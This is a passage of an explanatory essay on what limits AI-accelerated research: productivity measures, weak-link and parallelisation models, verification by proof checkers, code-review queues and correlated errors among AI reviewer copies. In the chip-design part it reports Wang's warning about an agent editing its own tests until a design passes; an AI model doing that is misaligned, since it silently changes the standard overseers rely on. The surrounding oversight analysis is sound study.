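How long this stage lasts depends on how unevenly AI improves. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters expected the gaps to be small, because an AI that can carry out long projects in varied situations needs general skills that should transfer to other work, and one that learns quickly from little data can pick up the rest. Newman was less sure, because most measurements of AI progress come from neat, self-contained tasks, and the same systems often do worse on real work. He wanted a full list of what AI companies do, with a speedup for each activity. Favaro and Wright have since sorted Anthropic's model development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that they published only aggregate shares, so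 outsiders cannot tell which activities are slow.

### What "four times more productive" means

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated AI made them about four times as productive. The figure appeared in Mythos Preview's system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that such a figure can mean several things with very different consequences.

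Greenblatt's preferred measure is serial labour acceleration. Suppose the company could give up AI and have everyone work X times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The serial acceleration is the X at which the company would be indifferent between that and its present situation. Parallel labour acceleration is defined the same way, but with X times as many people, who have the same skills and knowledge as the current staff, instead of faster ones. Greenblatt considers parallel acceleration much less useful than the same amount of serial acceleration, since more people cannot finish a chain of dependent steps any sooner.

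A third measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose an engineer spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her 80 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 116 hours, or 2.9 times as long. But she would never have built the dashboard by hand, and if it is worth only about as much as four hours of her ordinary work, her serial acceleration is close to 1.

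Greenblatt then estimated what a true serial acceleration of 4 would do. If staff and the computing power for experiments both became four times as fast, he reasons, research would go four times as fast. For changes in only one of them he uses

pace of research = (serial acceleration)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If staff work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to this research and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not make larger. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

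The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would give overall speedups of about 1.3 and 2.1. By his main formula, AI progress doubles at a serial acceleration of about 5.3, whereas he thinks the figure would be about 8 in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Anthropic's system card said that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times what the company saw. If that uplift was 4, doubling would take 40, which Greenblatt thought far too high. He also doubted the 4 and guessed that the true serial acceleration was about 1.55, which would speed up AI progress by less than a fifth.

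The formula puts no ceiling on the speedup, but the gains shrink quickly. An AI staff that thought 30 times as fast as equally able enhanced humans would do research about 6.5 times as fast on the same hardware. If training runs kept growing as before, total AI progress would be about 4.7 times as fast. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of up to about thirtyfold, and a firm ceiling could appear beyond that.

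### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to infer the serial acceleration from a different figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and used a Cobb-Douglas function, which gives an acceleration of the square root of 8, or 2.83. He was giving his own opinion and noted that colleagues disagreed.

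He then allowed coding and other work to be better or worse substitutes for each other. If β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how much faster an hour of coding has become, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and the rest of the work, then a researcher who divides her time as well as possible speeds up by

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this becomes 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g), which is Amdahl's formula. Amdahl's law is therefore the special case in which every unit of research needs code and other work in the same fixed proportions. If β is one half, the amount of research at most doubles, even if code takes no time to write, because the researcher can only move all her time to the other work. The amount of code she uses also at most doubles.

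So under fixed proportions, eight times as much code is impossible. Kwa worked out which combinations of g and σ would produce it:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The overall speedup hardly depends on σ. If σ is low, code is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers move their time away from coding. They can then have produced eight times as much code only if coding became enormously faster, which freed a lot of time. If σ is high, a smaller coding speedup is enough, because researchers spend most of their time coding. Kwa considers it reasonable that coding has sped up less than 23 times and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, so he concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

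That conclusion assumes that the extra code is useful. AI may write longer programs for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Taking 1.83 as the middle of that range, Kwa reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. If AI has also helped less with important code than with unimportant code, the overall speedup is then about 1.8 to 2.1. People also write tools they hardly need because AI makes it easy, and some enjoy it. Enough unneeded code could raise code output eightfold even if research required fixed proportions, so the data count against Amdahl's special case but don't rule it out.

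Kwa's own estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, a serial acceleration of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77 on fixed computing power, and doubling the pace of research takes a serial acceleration of about 3.5. Greenblatt's figure for doubling AI progress as a whole is higher, at 5.3, because it counts the contribution of larger training runs.

### Weak links

When tasks combine in fixed proportions, the slowest one determines the result. Economists call a theory a weak-link model if it combines many tasks and doing one badly reduces the value of the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have applied such a model to economic growth. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among tasks, some done by people and some by machines. AI can improve the machines at the tasks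 they already do or extend them to more tasks.

If AI becomes infinitely good at a share p of the work and σ is below 1, the speedup has a ceiling of (1 − p)^(−1/(1−σ)). The ceiling depends on both quantities:

| Share p that AI does instantly | σ = 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| One half | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

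The bottom row is Newman's example, in which 1% of the work resists AI. His cap of 100 holds only if the laboratory cannot substitute other work for that 1% at all. If coding takes half the time, speeding up coding alone can give a speedup of 5 only if σ is above about 0.57. With the σ of at least 0.5 that Kwa infers, work that resists AI would hardly constrain *AI 2027* if it were 1% of the total, but it still would if it were a third or half.

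Jones equates Amdahl's law with an elasticity of 0.5, because Amdahl's speedup is a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. That fits cases where each resource is tied to its own part of the job, as computing power and labour are in Davidson's formula. But a laboratory does better if it can move money from tasks AI has made cheap to tasks that are still expensive, so the table gives a ceiling of 2.25 for this case, compared with 1.5 from Amdahl's formula. The same σ can therefore give different ceilings in different models.

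Jones takes a third as the starting share of research spending that goes to machines, buildings and materials. With σ at 0.5, infinitely good machines at all those tasks would speed up progress 2.25 times. If AI could do only half of them, because equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges is not software, the gain would be 1.44 times. The gains are larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. Infinitely productive AI that did a quarter of that work, as well as everything machines already do, would speed up progress 4 times, and AI that did 90% of it would speed up progress 225 times. A tenfold speedup requires AI to do about half of the human tasks. Jones concludes that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at a few, and that Amodei's millions of geniuses would not bring a tenfold speedup if more than half of the human work had to happen outside a computer.

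The model also applies to making people more productive. Under the same assumptions, doubling the productivity of machines, which do a third of the work, raises the pace by 23%, while doubling the productivity of people, who do the other two thirds, raises it by 54%. Enhanced humans would work directly on the weak links. Their advantage over faster machines shrinks as AI takes over more of the human tasks, and disappears when AI can do them all.

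Evidence on σ comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who compared the results of research teams in hundreds of fields with the abilities of their members. The median across fields was about 0.5. The study measures how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, which may differ from how well a cheap machine task makes up for a scarce human one. Jones also points out that a computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is fair evidence against easy substitution, but only for cases where a single task improves. His model also measures progress per dollar and leaves out waiting time, so the ceilings for a cancer drug are lower than the table suggests.

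The model's ceilings rise if the share of human tasks keeps shrinking. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that only people can do some AI research tasks, and that better AI reduces their share. At his baseline σ of 0.61, which is also the value in the table's last column, each doubling of the total research done so far cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research elevenfold. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. In 80% of them, the speed at which AI becomes cheaper to run is a tighter constraint than the tasks left to people.

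That optimism about human tasks depends on strong assumptions. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks. He assumes that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it, and that real research has the same spread of task lengths as METR's 96 test tasks. Newman's complaint about neat benchmark tasks applies here. If short but messy tasks remain hard for AI, the human share falls more slowly and the ceiling rises less.

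Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models several research sectors that feed into one another. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in the model, within six years. In both models, the outcome depends on how fast the cap rises rather than on its size at any one time.

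### The parallelisation penalty

The weak-link models describe which tasks AI can do, but not how much a task gains from more copies. Growth economists usually represent that gain with a single exponent. They assume the pace of progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is the amount of research effort and λ, the parallelisation penalty, is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and a hundred times as many make progress ten times as fast. Economists also call this penalty the stepping-on-toes effect, because they usually attribute it to researchers duplicating one another's work.

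Unlike Amdahl's law, a penalty of this kind sets no ceiling on the speedup. Under Amdahl's law, if 5% of a job is serial, no number of copies can speed it up more than 20 times. With the penalty, if λ is 0.5, 400 copies speed up the work 20 times and a million copies speed it up 1,000 times. The two formulas can give similar results over a small range, so evidence from human research teams, which seldom grow by more than a few tens of times, may not show which is right.

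The exponent λ also makes sense only for copies, because a researcher who works ten times as fast does not duplicate her own work. If λ is 0.5, 900 AI researchers at human speed do the work of 30 people, while 30 AI researchers at 30 times human speed do the work of about 164. Models such as Tadepalli's combine speed and the number of researchers into a single quantity R and apply λ to all of it, so they undervalue speed if the penalty comes from duplicated work.

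### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, challenges the lack of a ceiling on the pace of research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A firm can always double its output of ordinary goods by doing everything twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Standard models, including the one that Eth and Davidson use in the Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion, assume that this is always possible to some extent. In these models, each doubling of the number of researchers raises the pace by the same proportion, however many there already are.

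Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, since someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once, so more of them could usefully work at the same time. He calls such tools parallelisation technology. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. The pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

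He describes three cases, depending on how fast this technology improves as the rest of technology advances. Suppose each doubling of AI technology takes twice as much research as the one before but makes four times as much AI research labour available. If nothing else limits progress, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take another year.

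- In the first case, parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, here fourfold per doubling. It never holds research back, and the two-year result stands.
- In the second case, it improves more slowly than that but faster than research gets harder, say 2.5-fold per doubling. Each doubling takes 80% as long as the last. Progress still explodes, but over five years.
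- In the third case, it only keeps up with the difficulty of research, improving twofold per doubling. Every doubling takes a year, so progress is steady and never accelerates.

The second and third cases assume that the technology is the scarcer input from the start. Trammell thinks that researchers were usually scarcer in the past, so we can learn little from past data about how fast the technology's limit can move. Estimates of the return to research are still useful. He agrees that there will be no explosion on fixed inputs if AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If it has improved faster, the outcome depends on a quantity nobody has measured.

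In his account, two things stop AI research from being perfectly parallelized. Each experiment contains a chain of computations that only faster chips can speed up, and thinkers have to avoid repeating one another, learn from one another's results and spread themselves over promising directions. He dismisses running every possible experiment and picking the best, because storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters, even at one bit each, would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

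AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, partly because they can read one another's code and logs immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but he expects that number to remain limited. Copies would also be held back by their shared blind spots. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, though he expects training to eventually make AI researchers more varied.

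The experiment he proposes would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and the same deadline. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model widely used for practice, train more efficiently. The experimenters would see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and by how much that size rises with better coordination tools. The deadline is fixed because research also slows over longer periods as the easy improvements run out, and the two effects are hard to tell apart. He also suggests studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently, many people could have found them at the same time, but if they work only in combination, researchers probably had to find them in order.

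Such an experiment would give better evidence than the five-agent teams in the earlier section, whose 20 jobs had fixed dependencies. It would still be weak evidence about frontier models, since training NanoGPT takes minutes, not months, and it would show only the ceiling for current agents and tools. Trammell's argument depends on how fast that ceiling rises, so someone would have to repeat the experiment as agents and tools improved. He himself says that limited parallelism may not delay an explosion at all.

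His ceiling applies to the number of researchers working at once, not to how fast or how good they are. He names better judgment as one of several ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers.

### How research taste loosens the cap

*AI 2027* had answered the bottleneck objection in advance by imagining an AI that is much better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and goes no faster, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of at most 2. But the forecasters argued that much better choices could more than double the pace. Newman accepted some of this, but doubted that good choices could compensate for every other slow activity. He also thought that choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI would learn long after it learned to carry them out.

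Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but better research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, reduces that amount. If a project spends a fraction w of its time waiting for experiments, and better taste cuts the number of experiments by a factor of q, the waiting time falls from w to w/q and the largest possible speedup rises from 1/w to q/w. For example, if experiments take half the time and better taste cuts their number to a quarter, the limit rises from 2 to 8. Enhanced humans with equally good taste would get the same reduction, so taste alone gives AI no lead over them.

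Speed can partly substitute for research taste, though, because a fast thinker can consider each experiment for longer. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each taking five days of thought and then five days to run, and each fourfold increase in thought per experiment halves the number needed. A person takes 100 days, and she can't finish sooner by thinking more, because the extra thought takes more time than it saves. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast and keeps her habits takes about 50 days. If it instead spent five days giving a single experiment 500 days' worth of thought, then five days running it, it would finish in 10 days, making it 10 times as fast as the person rather than about twice as fast.

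Trading thought for experiments in this way is what an elasticity of 1 means in practice, and 10 is the square root of 100, as the Cobb-Douglas formula predicts. The exchange rate in the example is invented. In a field where thought cannot replace observation, there would still be ten experiments and the lead would stay at 2.

Better models may also choose better experiments without taking longer. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this skill, known as research taste, by comparing AI systems with human experts. It estimates how much more progress a fixed amount of computing power produces when each model chooses the experiments. That multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, compared with about 8 points in one set of parameters for the AI Futures Project's model. With the faster rate, the share of simulations in which improving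 taste alone makes progress accelerate without limit rises from 51% to 88%. *TasteVal* describes these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts, and they assume that the parts of research taste it did not measure improve at the same pace.

However good its research taste, an AI must still run at least one experiment. In the ten-experiment project, that experiment takes five days, so even an AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as the person could finish at most 20 times as fast.

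## Verification: what can be checked in parallel

However fast an AI system works, somebody has to check its results before anyone can rely on them. Verification means testing a result against a stated standard, for example that a proof must follow from its axioms or that a program must give the right output for a set of inputs. Choosing the standard takes judgment and is harder to hand to copies. Checking against an existing standard is often much less work than producing the result, and easier to divide. Solving a hard Sudoku may take an hour of steps that depend on one another, but anyone can check the finished grid by looking at its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and 27 people could check one each.

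### Slow to compute, quick to check

Anyone who lacks the secret primes of a time-lock puzzle can check the answer only by repeating all the squarings. Cryptographers have since designed verifiable delay functions, which take a long time to compute however many processors are used, but give answers that anyone can check quickly. For example, checking an answer in MinRoot, the fifth-root calculation that Ethereum planned to use, takes three multiplications, because the checker raises the answer to the fifth power and compares the result with the original number.

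The cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski also devised a quick check for repeated squaring. Take the small puzzle from earlier, with n = 77, a starting number of 2, ten squarings and an answer of 16. After the solver announces the 16, the checker picks a prime number at random, say 7. The solver divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 7, which gives 146 with 2 left over, and sends the checker the remainder of 2^146 on division by 77, which is 53. The checker then confirms that 53^7 × 2^2 leaves 16 on division by 77. This works because 146 × 7 + 2 is 1,024, so the product has the same remainder as 2^1,024, which is the result of squaring 2 ten times. To pass off an arbitrary wrong answer, a cheat would need a number whose seventh power, multiplied by 2^2, left that answer on division by 77. With a large n and a prime that the cheat can't predict, nobody knows a practical way to find one. For a puzzle with 80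 trillion squarings, the checker needs only a few hundred multiplications.

Even without such a method, people can often divide the work of checking a chain that had to be produced in sequence. If the solver of Rivest's 80-trillion-step puzzle had recorded the result after every billion squarings, there would be 80,000 checkpoints. Each of 80,000 helpers could then start from one checkpoint, do a billion squarings and compare the result with the next checkpoint. At the pace of Fabrot's computer, this would take about 24 minutes, compared with more than three years for the original computation. In the formula, solving the puzzle is entirely serial work, but checking it from the checkpoints is almost entirely parallel. The same holds for a written argument if every step is written out and a reader can judge each one on its own.

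### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematicians can divide their checking in the same way with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean's kernel, the small core that the rest of the program relies on, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A proof that uses a lemma depends on the lemma's statement, not its proof, so computers can check both proofs at the same time. If a project has 1,000 lemmas that take a minute each to check, one computer needs nearly 17 hours and 1,000 computers need about a minute. Some of the work must still be done in order, because Lean has to process a definition before any theorem that mentions it.

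Fast checking also makes copies more useful for producing proofs. If one copy of an AI system has a 0.1% chance of proving a difficult lemma, at least one of 10,000 copies trying independently will almost certainly succeed. A referee who spent a day on each attempt would need 27 years to check them all, but the kernel rejects the wrong ones in minutes. Enhanced humans could use the same kernel at the same speed, so AI's lead here comes from writing the candidate proofs.

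The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The claim that some number below 5 satisfies n − 5 = 0 is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts a one-line proof of it. A statement can also rest on assumptions that contradict each other, in which case anything can be proved from them. Copies can catch some of these mistakes by testing small examples or trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. After that, somebody who knows what the theorem should state still has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

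In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Outsiders can check the formal proofs with Lean's kernel and then read only the statements and definitions. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have to read those line by line. If there were 200 such papers and each took a specialist two weeks, reading them would take 400 weeks of work. Many specialists could share the work, but only a few people may be competent to judge any one paper.

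Engineers who use formal proofs face the same problem with the statement to be proved. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives the example of an AI assistant that has to speed up part of a chip while "preserving throughput". This could mean one data transfer per clock cycle, a certain average rate when data arrive in bursts, or a limit on delay when the receiving part is busy. The assistant may choose the wrong meaning for both the design and its tests, so that a wrong design passes. Wang considers it especially dangerous to let an agent repair its own test until the design passes, because this changes the standard without anyone's approval.

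A design must also be rechecked when it changes, and Wang asks how much of the earlier evidence remains valid. Engineers can diagram the dependencies and discard every test result or proof that depends on something that changed. A one-line edit to a signal that feeds much of a chip may invalidate nearly everything, while a long rewrite of a self-contained part may invalidate very little. So checking can be divided well only if the parts have clear boundaries. Wang supports this argument with an invented example, not measurements from real projects.

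### When only the writing gets faster

Most software has no formal statement to prove, so programmers check one another's work by reading it. A developer saves changes in bundles called commits, then opens a pull request asking colleagues to inspect them before they go into the product. AI has made writing code much faster, so software teams show what happens when work is produced faster but not checked faster.

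Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Developers who had adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install.

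The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish software. The 1.3 therefore covers only autocomplete, which raised releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside the developer, which added another 20%. With those two kinds of tool alone, commits rose by a factor of 2.4, so the like-for-like comparison is 2.4 to 1.3.

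A causal reading is plausible because adopters and their matches were on similar paths before adoption. But developers chose when to adopt, and some might have taken up an AI tool because they were about to start a large project. Releases are also a crude measure of output, because one release may now contain more than it used to. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users were slow to find them, and the data don't show which.

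They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. From how the gains shrink at each stage, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the weak-link formula of the previous section, AI that did half of the work instantly would then speed up the whole by at most 2.5 times, compared with 4 times at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the padding makes the estimate too low. Kwa's figure of at least 0.5 concerned how researchers trade coding against their other work, so the two estimates may both be right.

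### Where the extra code waits

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied the review stage using records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They compared firms' records from before and after they adopted AI coding agents, making use of differences in when firms adopted them. The figures in their working paper have changed with each revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the version of 14 November 2026, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

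In that version, adopting agents raised lines of code by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. The time from opening a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Firms resolved 13.7% more of the tasks they had logged, a result that Chen and Stratton call borderline. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reported that the previous version had found no statistically significant gain in finished software, and that the average review had lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

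These delays can cancel the gain for an individual change. If a change used to take three days to write and seven to review, writing it instantly saves three days, but the longer review adds almost three and a half. The firm completes more changes in total, but each one arrives slightly later. The November figures also imply that about twice as many pull requests are open at any moment, because there are 35.7% more of them and each stays open 56.1% longer.

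Hiring more people would not shorten the queue quickly. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so the number of people who understand each part of a system limits how much a firm can check. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms increased the labour spent on review by 43.4% and reduced the labour spent on coding by 22.7%. Copies of an AI reviewer could all read the whole codebase at once, which might give them an advantage over any number of newly trained people, enhanced or not. In Chen and Stratton's simulations of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding.

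*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company that dealt with the queue differently. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per developer had roughly doubled by the tenth month.

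| At the company | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Based on the shares in the table, about nine times as many changes went through with no human review. So the number of changes a person could review properly hardly changed, and the company handled the additional ones with software and quick approvals.

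He and colleagues make a causal claim only about output. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use. Other statistical methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. The review figures in the table are simple trends, so other changes at the company could have contributed to them. They also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. This is a correlation, because the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written and the AI may have done the harder ones.

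At Chen and Stratton's firms, reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change, while at He's company the share of changes with any written comment fell by almost half. Woodruff suggests that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. He's company had also made merged pull requests its measure of success, which gave reviewers a reason to approve. Results from wider samples are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, the same share as before coding agents. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but that gap disappears when the calculation weights by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for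 it. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds much less review in open-source projects, where 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no outside review or comment.

Thinner or slower review has not visibly harmed quality so far. Developers at the company in He's study did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Both measures count only faults that somebody noticed, so they would miss a security hole that nobody had yet exploited, or working code that no one at the company understands any more.

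### AI as the reviewer

The delays in these studies come from human reviewers, and copies of an AI system could in principle read every change as it arrived. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have already built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. Most firms had not gone nearly that far by March 2026. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes the previous version of Chen and Stratton's paper, in which 80% of firms used some AI review tool, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests.

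The best argument for using AI to check scientific papers is that it can examine details no human reviewer has time for. In *ai reviewer* (2026), a researcher describes giving one of his own papers to an AI agent, which rederived every mathematical claim with a computer algebra program. It found a π/2 that should have been π/4, and two mistakes in his error-bar formula that mostly cancelled but left the uncertainty 30% too small. None of his co-authors or peer reviewers had checked these lines. This work can be done almost entirely in parallel, since a hundred copies could each check one equation. The agent could not check most of the paper's measured values because it would have needed the data or the laboratory.

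Gary King and Steven Worthington, who run a Harvard service that pays scholars to review drafts before submission, tested AI on whole reviews. Inside Higher Ed reported the results before their paper had been peer reviewed. They took 134 reviews that people had written between 2019 and 2026, covering 124 papers, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each pair and preferred the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The human reviews were a demanding comparison, since journal editors had praised the service's work. King had expected to find a justification for human reviewing.

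The perfect score is weaker evidence than the editors' 87%, because a language model acting as judge may favour text written the way language models write, with tidy structure and a comment under every heading. Using a different company's model as judge reduces the problem, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. The editors' 87% is about 26 of 30 judgments. If those were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, but they were not fully independent because they covered only ten papers. The result is still good evidence that experienced editors prefer these AI reviews.

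However, people may prefer a review because it is clear, thorough and polite, even if it misses a mistake that invalidates the paper. A better test would be to insert known errors into sound papers and count how many each kind of reviewer finds, along with how many false complaints each makes, since authors have to answer every complaint. King and Worthington's comparison measures neither, so it supports using AI to draft reviews more than it supports relying on AI alone to reject bad science.

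King and Worthington suggest that journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. Authors would run the journal's official AI prompt on their paper, then submit the paper with the resulting review and their response to it. An editor would decide, perhaps after a further AI review from a private prompt. King imagines the process taking a week and a half. Authors would presumably keep revising until the official prompt found no problems, so the private prompt would matter most. They also warn that AI reviews tend to favor conventional views and could make science more uniform. If every journal used the same few models, they might all reject the same unusual paper.

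### Copies that miss the same flaw

Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. If a second reviewer's misses had nothing to do with the first's, the two together would miss 4%, and five reviewers would miss about 0.03%. But copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws, which statisticians call correlated error. Let m be the share of flaws that one copy misses and b the share that every copy misses. If the copies miss the other flaws independently, each with probability q = (m − b)/(1 − b), then N copies together miss

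b + (1 − b)q^N

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving b. The table shows the effect when one copy misses 20% of flaws and a quarter of those are invisible to every copy.

| Number of copies | Flaws missed if errors are independent | Flaws missed if 5% are invisible to every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 5.0% |

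Errors that every copy misses limit the value of adding copies, much as the serial share limits speedup in Amdahl's law. After three copies, adding more helps almost not at all. Running the same model faster doesn't help either, unless it uses the time saved for a different kind of check, such as running the program instead of reading it.

Extra copies also raise more false alarms. If each copy wrongly objects to 2% of sound changes, and people have to review every change that any copy objects to, ten independent copies would send them about 18% of the sound changes. Those reviews would use up the human attention that the AI reviewers were meant to save.

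The blind spot matters more when the same model wrote the work. An AI that checks its own draft removes the flaws it can see, so those left are mostly hard for it to see. In the example, the writer finds and fixes 80% of its flaws. A quarter of the remaining flaws are invisible to every copy, and a fresh copy reviewing the work misses about 37% of all that remain. The same reviewer would miss only 20% of the flaws in other people's work, so a test on that work would understate its miss rate on its own model's work by almost half.

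Wang makes the same point about chip design, where running one flawed check through several models adds little confidence because the models may share training data or a mistaken reading of the requirements. He suggests having different people write the requirements and the design, combining different methods of checking, hiding some tests from the designing agent, and not letting that agent approve its own work. Each measure addresses a different way two checkers can go wrong together, and only combining methods requires more computing.

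A second model from another company would help if it had a different blind spot. So would a human reviewer, even one who was worse at the job overall. The 5% in the example is invented, but suppose a person misses 40% of flaws, twice as many as one AI copy, and does so independently of the AI. Adding that person to the ten copies would cut the missed flaws from 5% to 2%, which no number of extra copies could do.

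## Judgment: decisions that are hard to divide or delegate

Checking a result requires a standard, and somebody has to choose it. Judgment means making decisions that have no agreed test, such as which question deserves a year's work, whether the evidence is strong enough to act on, or whether to approve a design. Competent people can disagree about such decisions, and no program can settle the disagreement.

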